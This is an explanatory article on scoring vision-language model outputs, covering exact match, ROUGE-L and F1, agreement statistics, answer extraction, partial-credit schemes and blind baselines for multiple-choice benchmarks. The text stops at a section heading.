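# Choosing evaluation metrics for vision-language model outputs: exact-match accuracy and ROUGE-L

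## What is being scored, and the basic ways to score it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use them to answer questions about photographs, write captions, help edit pictures and steer robots. To measure how well a model does these tasks, researchers run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of images and questions, each with an answer that someone has accepted beforehand. They then use an evaluation metric, a rule that turns each of the model's answers into a number. That number depends on the metric as well as on the model.

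Exact match and ROUGE-L are two old and very common metrics that compare a model's answer, called the candidate, with an accepted answer, called the reference. Exact match gives the candidate 1 point if its text is the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L measures how many words the candidate shares, in the same order, with a reference sentence that a person wrote.

### Three forms of answer

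Tan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2019), in *Expressing Visual Relationships via Language*, collected pairs of photographs from web forums where people post a picture and ask strangers to edit it. One pair shows a scene before and after an editor took the people out of it. Given the two photographs, their model wrote "Remove the people from the picture." Suppose that a human annotator had written the same sentence, so that it can serve as the reference. (The real test pairs have three references each, by three different people. One is enough for the arithmetic below.)

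A benchmark can use this pair in several ways. A multiple-choice question is the easiest to score. The prompt, the text given with the images, lists options: (A) the editor brightened the sky, (B) the editor removed the people, (C) the editor cropped the picture, (D) the editor added a car. The model answers with only a letter, "B". The wrong options are called distractors.

Without the options, the model has to answer "What did the editor remove?" with a short answer of its own, such as a word, a number or a name. The reference here would be "people". This can cause scoring problems, since "the people", "everyone" and "the tourists" might all be right.

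The prompt can instead ask how to turn the first photograph into the second, and the model writes one or more sentences. "Remove the people from the picture" is a relation expression, which describes how one image relates to the other, here by naming the edit. "The people are gone" would be a change caption, which describes what differs. Many other sentences would be equally good answers.

All of these forms are widely used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, some of them with images. Free responses appeared in 46.4% of the benchmarks, multiple choice in 40.0% and answers of a few words in 38.5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix the forms.

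### Three families of scorer

The simplest scorer checks whether the model's answer and the reference are the same string. If both are "B", the answer gets 1 point, and accuracy is the average over all questions. Software usually normalizes capitalization and punctuation before the comparison. The check takes almost no compute, and two laboratories that run the same code on the same outputs get the same figure. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of their benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. It works perfectly for option letters, fairly well for short answers, and hardly at all for sentences. For example, the annotator guide in *HumanEdit* (2024), a dataset of image edits, contains the instruction "Remove all the people." That wording is perfectly good, but it scores 0 against the reference "remove the people from the picture".

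Word-overlap metrics give partial credit by counting the words, or short runs of words, that the candidate and the reference share. ROUGE-L is one of these metrics, as is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. *Perspectives and Prospects on Transformer Architecture for Cross-Modal Tasks* (Shin, Ishii and Narihira, 2021), a survey of models that combine language and vision, reports that tasks with a fixed set of answers are usually scored by plain accuracy, and captions by several overlap metrics side by side. Overlap scores are still quick to compute and repeatable, but they need a human-written reference, and they compare only wording, without using the image.

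The remaining family of methods is judgement, in which a person looks at the images, reads the candidate and decides whether it is right, or which of two candidates is better. Tan and colleagues used this method on 100 of their editing pairs, comparing a caption from a basic version of their model with one from the full version. The full version won 24 times and the basic version 11 times. Both captions were good in 5 cases, and neither was good in the other 60. On the same dataset, the full version scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L and the basic version scored 34.66. The full version came out ahead by both methods, but nobody could have told from the ROUGE-L scores that neither caption was good in most cases.

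Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second model often replaces them. This model, called an LLM judge, decides whether a candidate is correct, usually given the question and a reference. Some judges are also given the image. *VHELM* (2024), a broad benchmark for vision-language models from Stanford University and partners, uses a judge that rates the match between candidate and reference from 1 to 5.

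### Precision, recall and F1

Word overlap rests on two fractions. Take "remove all the people" as the candidate. It has four words, and three of them (remove, the, people) also occur in the reference. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that are in the reference, here 3/4 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the candidate supplies. The reference has six words, so recall is 3/6 or 0.50. (The reference contains "the" twice and the candidate contains it once, so only one "the" counts as shared.)

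Either fraction is easy to push up on its own. The one-word candidate "people" has a precision of 1. A rambling paragraph of 60 words that happens to include all six words of the reference has a recall of 1. What is wanted is a number that is high only when both are high, and the usual choice is their harmonic mean, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

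For "remove all the people", F1 is 0.60. Dividing the overlap by the average of the two totals is a quicker way to get the same figure, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives this method in a medical setting. Here, three shared words divided by an average length of five is 0.60. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The rambling paragraph has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

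| Candidate | Words | Shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove the people from the picture | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| remove all the people | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| people | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| add the people to the picture | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-L uses the same two fractions, except that the shared words must also come in the same order.

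### Validity and reliability

As the last row of the table shows, "Add the people to the picture" scores higher than "remove all the people", even though the first is the opposite of the right answer and the second is correct. The metric is therefore not valid for this pair of candidates.

A metric is valid to the extent that it tracks what people call correct, and reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when the measurement is repeated. Both ideas come from educational testing, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied them to metrics for generated text. In classical test theory, an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*. Random error makes a metric less reliable, but it averages out over many repetitions. Error that always shifts scores in the same direction makes the metric less valid, and repeating the measurement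 doesn't remove it.

The narrowest test of a metric's consistency is to score the same outputs twice. Exact match and ROUGE-L always give the same scores because they are fixed calculations. An LLM judge may not, since language models often generate text with some randomness. Xiao and colleagues propose scoring the outputs of several models twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A wider test is to use different questions of the same kind and check whether the models still rank in the same order.

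One can also check a measurement by changing something about the test that should make no difference. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) varied only the typography of the answer options in multiple-choice questions about images, using letters or numerals, dots or brackets, and commas or line breaks. They ran the resulting 48 formats, all with the same meaning, on seven models and five datasets. On one dataset, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first place between two formats, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points in accuracy. The measurement as a whole is therefore not repeatable, even though the scorer always gives the same output the same score.

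Good repeatability does not guarantee validity either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient". In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had models answer questions about videos and ran most of their scorers three times on the same answers. Accuracy typically moved by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the largest standard deviation was 0.65 points. But they also scored the open-ended answers with two LLM judges, and for one model on one benchmark, accuracy was 63.2% with the first judge and 54.0% with the second. Each judge would give almost the same figure if run again, but the two figures cannot both be the share of correct answers. Only a comparison with human judgments can show which judge is closer to the truth, if either is.

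### Measuring agreement with people

How to do that comparison depends on the type of score. If the person's and the metric's scores are both simply right or wrong, the obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree. But this can make a bad metric look good. Suppose a person marks 90 of 100 answers as correct. A metric that marks 90 answers as correct at random will agree with the person about 82% of the time.

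Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce if each rater kept their own habits:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the random scorer would get. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal and the other calls 9 abnormal. They agree on 17 of the 20, so $p_o$ is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 for "abnormal" plus 0.70 × 0.55 for "normal", or 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), which is 0.69. The same calculation can test a metric if a human marker replaces one obstetrician and the metric replaces the other.

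Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that Cohen's kappa fits only designs in which the same two raters score every item; a changing pool of annotators needs a different statistic. Many papers also interpret kappa using a 1977 scale that labels values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". That scale was made for human raters in behavioural science, and Caban sees no reason why it should decide whether an LLM judge is good enough. Kappa can also be high because both raters share a blind spot and make the same mistakes.

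Captions rarely get a plain right or wrong. People grade them, often on a five-point scale, and a metric gives them a fraction. The two kinds of number are not comparable directly, but the orders are, and Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. Following the description in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, take every pair of captions that people scored differently. If the metric puts the same caption ahead, the pair is concordant (*C*), and if it puts the other one ahead, the pair is discordant (*D*). When there are no ties,

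$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose a person ranks the four candidate captions in the order the table lists them, with "add the people to the picture" last because it is false. Four captions make six pairs. F1 orders four of these pairs as the person does and gets two wrong, because it places the false caption above both "remove all the people" and "people". Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Papers often multiply tau by 100, and they use several variants that treat ties differently, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

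Tau also combines two abilities. Zhang and colleagues show that over a whole test set it splits exactly into a part for spotting the captions with the lowest human score, most of which are obvious mismatches, and a part for ranking the rest. Modern caption metrics are nearly perfect at the first part, which accounts for most of the correlation that papers report. A respectable tau may therefore be weak evidence that a metric can tell a good caption from a slightly better one.

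### Easy to score, or close to real use

An option letter can be scored without judgement, but it is the form of answer that ordinary users want least. Nobody who asks a model what changed between two photographs supplies four options, one of them right. People ask for sentences, which are harder to score automatically because they are open-ended, as *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes of image captions.

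*VHELM* avoids human marking to keep runs cheap, fast and consistent, and rewords as many questions as possible into multiple choice. For example, it follows "Is this a …?" with "(a) Yes (b) No" and an instruction to reply with the letter. All but four of its test sets use accuracy as their score. However, the rewording slightly changes what the test measures, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that rankings from multiple choice correlate only weakly with rankings from open-ended answers.

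*Embodied4C* (2025), a benchmark for models that navigate, keeps every question open-ended. It scores numerical answers with numerical measures and uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to mark free-text answers from 0 to 100. This brings the questions closer to real use, but the free-text results are only as trustworthy as GPT-5's marking.

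## Scoring option letters and short answers by exact match

The multiple-choice question about the edited photographs had four options, and the correct one was (B), that the editor removed the people. Scoring a model's answer by exact match takes five steps.

1. The prompt asks for a format, for example "Answer with the letter of the correct option only."
2. A program extracts the answer. The model may reply "B", or "(B)", or with three paragraphs that end in "so the answer is B", and the program has to find the letter in each.
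3. The program normalizes what it found, so that "b." and "B" become the same string.
4. It compares the result with the key.
5. It averages the points over all questions.

Write $r_i$ for the model's response to question *i*, $a_i$ for the keyed answer, *e* for extraction and *n* for normalization. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,n(e(r_i)) = n(a_i)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Readers usually see only the average, but *e* and *n* can both move it a long way.

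### Chance and sampling error

Accuracies are easy to compare because they lie between 0 and 1 on every benchmark, they need no judge, and the score expected from guessing is simple to calculate.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *p* of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets a quarter of the guesses right, so its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. A model that scores 62.5% therefore knows half of the answers: 50 points come from knowledge and 12.5 from luck. For any chance level *c*,

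$$p = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

which is Cohen's kappa again, with chance accuracy in the place of chance agreement.

Correcting for chance matters when benchmarks differ in their number of options. On the six video benchmarks that Piercy and colleagues used, chance accuracy ranges from 12.8% on Video-MME v2 to 37.3% on QBench-Video, where some questions are yes-or-no. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.6% on Perception Test, where chance is 31.6%, and 80.6% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20.0%. After correction, its EgoSchema score is slightly higher, at 75.8% compared with 74.6% on Perception Test.

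The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options is crude. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, will score 50% on average, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers.

The size of the test matters too. If the questions are a random sample of the questions one might have asked, an accuracy *a* on *N* of them has a 95% interval of roughly

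$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

If a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 6.8 points, so its accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Gemini's score on the 454 questions of Perception Test has a margin of about 3.5 points, and its 86.7% on the 4,996 questions of NExT-QA has a margin of 0.9 points.

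The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in video benchmarks they often aren't. Four of the six datasets ask several questions about one video, and a model that misreads the video may miss all of them. Piercy and colleagues therefore draw whole videos at random with replacement, keep all the questions about each one, recompute the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. Resampling individual questions would have made the intervals too narrow.

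Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation, because only the questions where one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If, out of 200 questions, model X alone is right on 14 and model Y alone on 6, X leads by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give a margin near 10 points.

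### Finding the answer in the response

All of this assumes that the program read the answers correctly. Piercy and colleagues found that the scorers released with EgoSchema and QBench-Video accept only a bare option letter, so they mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong. On one QBench-Video run, in which the model wasn't shown the video, the released scorer gave 17.3%. The same responses scored 50.8% once a language model had extracted the letters. The released scorer's result was so low because 562 of the 868 answers had parentheses, "(B)" instead of "B". Random letters would have scored 37.3%, so a score of 17.3% was already a sign that something was wrong.

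Extraction errors lower scores more for models that reason at length before answering. *Learning to Look* (2026) reports a case from VLMEvalKit, a toolkit that runs vision-language models on many benchmarks. Under the toolkit's default extraction, without an LLM judge, one model scored 8.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. The researchers then rescored the same saved responses with a fixed sequence of rules, using the first that found an answer. They took the last explicit answer phrase, then a letter in bold, then whatever the toolkit's own rule found in the last line, and finally an option's text if exactly one appeared in the last 300 characters. The score rose to 55.1%.

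Another result from the same toolkit looks similar, but its cause is less certain. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested a small model, SmolVLM2, on 1,000 questions from each of several benchmarks. The model scored 73.2% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, and 0.0% on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. Some GQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that always answered "yes" would score above zero. A format mismatch is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require checking the raw responses.

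The order of the rules matters as well as their number. For AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, *ESC* (2026) tries six rules in turn:

1. the whole response is one valid letter;
2. a phrase such as "the answer is X";
3. a letter in parentheses;
4. a letter at the very start, followed by a delimiter or a space;
5. the text of one of the options;
6. any valid letter standing alone.

This order is sensible because it puts the most explicit evidence first, but it can still misread a response. In "A crowd has disappeared, which matches the editor removed the people," the first three rules match nothing, and the fourth treats the opening "A" as option A before the fifth can match the text of option B.

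*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a study of text-only reasoning models, shows that several common rules can extract different answers from the same response. One rule took an answer from the middle of the model's reasoning. Another took the last capital letter, a "C" that stood for a unit of measurement.

Many evaluations now use rules for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. *Promptception* (2025) and *LEMON* (2026) both work this way. The danger is that the extractor starts answering the question itself. *LEMON* asks OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer "the most probable choice" when a response names no option, and a capable extractor can turn a vague response into a correct letter. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) is stricter. Its extractor sees the response and the options, has instructions not to infer a missing answer or repair the reasoning, and counts refusals and unclear responses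 as wrong. Piercy and colleagues add a safeguard in code: if the extractor returns anything other than a valid label, the program keeps the raw response, which then scores 0. A failed extraction can therefore cost a model a point but never win it one. (The extractor can still pick the wrong valid letter.)

Rule-based extraction works well on some benchmarks. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, measured the share of responses in which its rules found a valid option. The average was 99.33% for five proprietary models and 95.07% for ten open ones, which leaves little room for large errors. The exception was Llama-4-Maverick at 77.14%. If unreadable responses count as wrong, that model cannot score above 77.14%, even if all its answers are correct. The extraction rate is easy to compute, and without it a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from wrong answers or from answers the rules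 failed to extract.

Researchers disagree about whether a badly formatted answer should lose points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) deliberately counts failed extractions as errors, on the ground that a model should be able to follow the requested format. In its text-only tests, models must put the final answer inside a LaTeX box. With the same instruction in both languages, extraction failed on 13.33% of the English responses and 97.99% of the Korean ones from the small model Gemma-3-4B-It. Piercy and colleagues instead recommend permissive extraction, so that formatting errors never count as errors of perception. They seem right for a benchmark meant to measure vision. The Korean failures are worth reporting, but as a separate number, because an accuracy near zero would suggest that the model didn't know the answers.

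### Short answers and ten annotators

When a question has no options, the model answers in its own words, and the scoring program needs more normalization. The standard method comes from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a large dataset for visual question answering. Its program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles, so "The people." becomes "people" and "Seven" becomes "7". Applying the same steps to multiple choice can delete the answer, because the option "A" becomes "a" and is then removed as an article.

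Normalization doesn't touch synonyms, or even plurals. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers "dog" where the key has "dogs". Agrawal and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by asking ten people each question and giving credit for agreement with any of them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

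Suppose ten annotators say what the editor removed, and five answer "people", three "tourists" and two "crowd". A model scores 1 for "people" or "tourists", 2/3 for "crowd" and 0 for "everyone", although "everyone" is just as good an answer.

The official calculation includes a step that the formula doesn't show. It leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, scores the answer against the other nine, and averages the ten scores. This treats models like people, since an annotator's answer can be compared only with those of the other nine. An answer that matches three annotators scores 2/3 when one of those three is left out and 1 when any of the other seven is, so its average is 0.9. An answer needs four matches for full credit.

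The researchers rejected softer scores. Word embeddings place words with similar uses close together, so they would have put "left" next to "right". ROUGE and BLEU would have added little because 89.32% of the answers were a single word, and an overlap score on single words is the same as exact match. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) uses the same formula and gives the same reasons.

Unlike option letters, short answers have no chance level that can be worked out from the question. The nearest substitute is the score from giving the same answer every time, and Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%. They also measured human agreement by scoring people's answers against other people's. It was 83.30% overall, with 95.77% on yes-or-no questions but only 72.67% on questions that called for something other than yes, no or a number. People's answers differ partly because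 they disagree and partly because they word the same answer differently, such as "happy" and "joyful". A model can score higher than the human figure because it can learn to give the most popular answer every time, while any one person will sometimes give a rarer one.

Consensus can also be too generous. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier survey, points out that if five people say "yes" and five say "no", both answers earn full marks. The same survey notes that consensus helps little with longer answers, because people rarely write the same phrase. In the Visual7W dataset, 27% of the answers have three or more words. Collecting ten answers to every question is also expensive.

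### Near misses in text and numbers

Some questions ask the model to read a sign or a label. A model may look at the right sign and get one character wrong, and exact match then gives it the same 0 as a model that looked at the wrong sign. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, proposed Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, or ANLS, to separate the two cases. The Levenshtein distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a value *NL* between 0 and 1, and the score for one answer is

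$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - NL & \text{if } NL < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } NL \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

ANLS uses the best match when a question has several accepted answers, then averages the scores over all questions. The cutoff is based on a guess that when half the characters are wrong, the model has probably picked the wrong piece of text rather than misread the right one.

One question asks where a train is going, and the answer is "New York". A model that answers "New Yark" has made one error in eight characters, so *NL* is 0.125 and the score is 0.875, which seems fair. Another question asks for the exit number on a street sign and accepts "2" or "Exit 2". The answer "Exit 3" differs from "Exit 2" by one character out of six and scores 0.83, while "3" scores 0, even though both name the same wrong exit. ANLS measures how well a model read the characters, so it can give partial credit for a wrong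 price, date or exit number.

Chart evaluations usually relax exact match by allowing a numeric tolerance. In ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, a number is correct if it is within 5% of the reference, but text has to match exactly, as *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) explains. If the reference is 40, any answer from 38 to 42 gets full credit. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists many chart benchmarks and models that use the same 5% tolerance.

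The 5% tolerance doesn't work for numbers that aren't quantities, such as years. Five percent of 2008 is about 100, so if the correct answer is 2008, the rule accepts every year from 1908 to 2108. *EvoChart* (2024) points out this flaw and sorts its questions in advance, requiring an exact match for values printed on the chart and allowing the 5% only for values that a reader has to estimate. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% for most numbers but requires years to be exact.

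There is nothing special about 5%, and other papers use tighter tolerances. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) had people estimate values from charts without printed numbers, found that they stayed within 2%, and set the tolerance there. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests how well models convert documents into structured data, allows 1% on charts with printed labels. It calculates the 1% from the larger of the candidate and reference values, so swapping them doesn't change the result. A wider tolerance can only raise accuracy, so chart scores at 5% and 2% aren't comparable. The 2% tolerance is better justified because it is based on how accurately people can read charts.

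### Where equality is too strict, and where loosening it goes wrong

Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the key. In GQA, which has one accepted answer per question, the key for "Who is holding the bat?" is "batter", so "batsman" scores 0. In *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much this lowers models' scores on GQA. They went through 600 questions by hand and sorted the problems they found.

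| Problem | Share of the 600 questions |
|---|---|
| A synonym or broader term would also be right | 9.1% |
| Singular or plural would also be right | 1.0% |
| Several different answers are correct | 7.0% |
| The question could refer to more than one object | 5.8% |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3% |
| The accepted answer is wrong | 6.7% |

A more tolerant scorer can help with the problems in the top three rows, which account for about 17% of the questions. The other rows account for nearly as many, but those problems are faults in the questions or the answer key, which string comparison can't fix.

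For the repairable part, the researchers built a set of alternatives for every accepted answer, drawing candidates from two databases of word meanings and two sets of word embeddings. As the VQA researchers had feared, the embeddings produced wrong alternatives, such as "man" for "woman". To filter these out, the researchers took 50 sentences containing the accepted answer, swapped in the alternative, and had a language model score from 0 to 1 whether the new sentence followed from the old one. They dropped alternatives with an average score below 0.5 and kept the best six. A model's answer then receives the average score of the alternative it matches.

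Scoring with these sets raised the LXMERT model's accuracy from 60.06% to 64.55% on GQA, but only from 69.98% to 70.80% on VQA, where ten people had already supplied alternatives. So most of the gain on GQA probably comes from answers that several annotators would have supplied. The choice of scorer can also determine whether a change to a model counts as progress. When Luo and colleagues trained LXMERT on the sets as well, its exact-match accuracy fell to 59.02%, but its accuracy under the sets rose to 65.22%.

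The sets agree fairly well with human judgment. Three annotators voted on each alternative, and the overlap between the automatic sets and the approved ones (shared entries divided by all entries in either) was 80.5%. But each set depends only on the answer word, not the image. The set for "road" contains "paved", whether or not the road in the image is paved. The set for "women" contains "people", which is accurate but doesn't answer a question about which people are shown.

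Another approach keeps one reference and loosens the comparison. In *ReasonVQA*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested models on open-ended questions that need outside knowledge, such as the height of a church in the picture. They scored the answers by exact match, by substring match and by semantic similarity, in which a small language model turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are. Exact match gave low scores, substring matching higher ones, and semantic similarity consistently high ones. They support the semantic score with the example of a model answering "a man" when the reference is "male", which is correct but scores 0 under both string methods.

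Another of their examples is less convincing. A model answered "very high" where the reference was "390 meters", and the researchers describe such answers as "often not entirely incorrect". But someone who asks how tall a church is learns nothing from "very high", so 0 seems the right score. They also write that semantic similarity aligns closely with human judgment, but the 20 people in their user study rated the questions and the reference answers, not the metric. Similarity scores are also harder to interpret. GPT-4o's 62.8 on one version of the dataset is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean 62.8% of the answers were right.

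Substring matching can run in either direction. Tran and colleagues check whether the model's answer occurs among the words of the reference. According to Kaya and colleagues, OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, instead checks whether the reference occurs inside the model's answer. These cases, with articles already removed, show that the two directions produce different mistakes.

| Reference | Candidate | Right? | Equal | Reference inside candidate | Candidate inside reference |
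|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | a dog | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | it is a dog | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | not a dog | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| man | woman | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New York | York | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| male | a man | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking whether the candidate contains the reference gives credit for "it is a dog" when the reference is "dog", so it appeals to people who score wordy models. It also accepts "not a dog", and it accepts "woman" for "man" if the program searches for characters instead of whole words. Matching whole words fixes the "woman" error but not the negation error. The rule also rewards hedging, since "a dog or a cat or possibly a fox" is marked correct whichever of those animals is in the picture. Exact match avoids all of these errors. On short answers, it mostly errs by rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording, whereas a substring score can be too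 low on one question and too high on the next.

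## Checking what multiple-choice accuracy hides

Exact match on option letters tends to overstate what a model can do, because the model can pick the right letter without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

In the earlier question about the edited photographs, the right option was (B), that the editor removed the people, and the distractors were a brighter sky, a crop and an added car. A model that is bad at comparing photographs could still choose B. It might rule out two options because the second photograph has the same dull sky and no car, then guess between the other two. It might ignore the photographs and choose B because people on editing forums often want strangers removed. It might tend to answer B regardless of the question. Or it might guess a letter because the prompt requires one.

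| How a model can get the right letter | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It answers from the wording alone | Withhold the image or video | The score stays above chance |
| It prefers a letter or position | Shuffle, relabel or rotate the options | The answer follows the letter, not the content |
| It rules out weak distractors | Withhold the image; remove the options | The model can't produce the answer itself |
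| It guesses because it has to | Remove the options, or offer "cannot tell" | Wrong answers replace lucky ones |

### Withholding the image

A model's blind baseline is its score when it is given the question and the options but not the image or video. If every question required the image or video, the blind baseline would equal chance.

Piercy and colleagues measured it on six video benchmarks. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which took in the video and answered directly, and an agent called the Gaia loop, which inspects parts of a video over several steps before it answers. These are Gemini's scores, in percent:

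| Benchmark | Chance | Best text rule | No video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 |

Without the video, Gemini kept 51% of its accuracy on average, and the agent kept 50%. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, so counting only the points above chance better measures how much a model can get from the wording. By that measure, Gemini kept 29%, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema.

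The extra points come from the wording. When the researchers hid the question and options, leaving only the video and an instruction to guess a letter, accuracy fell to about chance on all six benchmarks. One question in EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos, is about techniques for working with clay and a clay mould, and only one of the five options mentions a clay mould. Another is about which two materials someone used to stir paint, and only one option names two. Other questions test general knowledge. One in LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, is about the color of Melania Trump's coat at a meeting in Helsinki, which a model could know from news reports.

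Even a program with no model in it can exploit such patterns. The "best text rule" column comes from five fixed rules, which include choosing the longest option, the option that shares the most words with the question, and the option least like the others. The best rule on each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. (The researchers picked the best rule after seeing the scores, so this is a generous estimate of what these rules can do.)

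A model with a high blind baseline can answer many of the questions without looking, but it may still use the video when it has one. A model whose blind baseline is at chance may still not be doing the intended task when it sees the video. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) gave models episodes of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and asked in what order a named character changes outfits, with five options. InternVL2-8B, a small open model, scored 38.0% on 129 questions with frames from the episode and 18.6%, about chance, with black frames. The video clearly helped, since the model got 31 questions right only with it and 6 only without it.

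The researchers then changed only the character's name in the question. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so the answer should usually change, but InternVL2 chose a different letter in only 26.6% of 124 cases. It did so more often when the new character's gender was different (40.0%) than when it was the same (11.9%). The model seems to recognize outfits and roughly what kind of person wears them, without identifying the characters. Because the options may not include the new character's outfits, the test can show only whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct.

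Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran a similar test on photographs. They took questions from the POPE benchmark that ask whether a certain object is in the picture, and used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The right answer was now always "no", yet six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Most of the models they tested scored 50% on POPE without any image, which is chance, so the blind baseline alone would not have revealed this problem.

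### Blind scores on still images

Many benchmarks with still images have high blind baselines too. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D's questions about diagrams and 51.2% on MMMU's college-level questions. Without an image, Lan and colleagues' models fell to near chance on POPE but scored between 38% and 51% on A-OKVQA, where chance is 25% because each question has four options. Lan and colleagues nonetheless write that all their models fall to near chance.

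The result of a blind test can depend on whether the prompt mentions the missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and often described the missing pictures as if they had seen them. When the researchers instead told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. A blind test that mentions the missing image can therefore make a benchmark seem to depend more on vision than it does. It is safer to remove only the video and leave the prompt unchanged, as Piercy and colleagues did.

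A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark may also miss patterns that a trained one would find. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) compares a blind language model, Qwen2-7B, before and after training on a benchmark's text. Before training, the model scored about chance, with 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about video, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench as a whole, where the questions follow templates, but only about 5 on MMStar.

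Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists and all the leading vision-language models they tested, without seeing an X-ray. A vision-language model trained on the same questions could learn the same patterns in the text, and its accuracy would then overstate how well it reads X-rays. An ordinary blind test of other models might not reveal this.

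### Moving and relabelling the options

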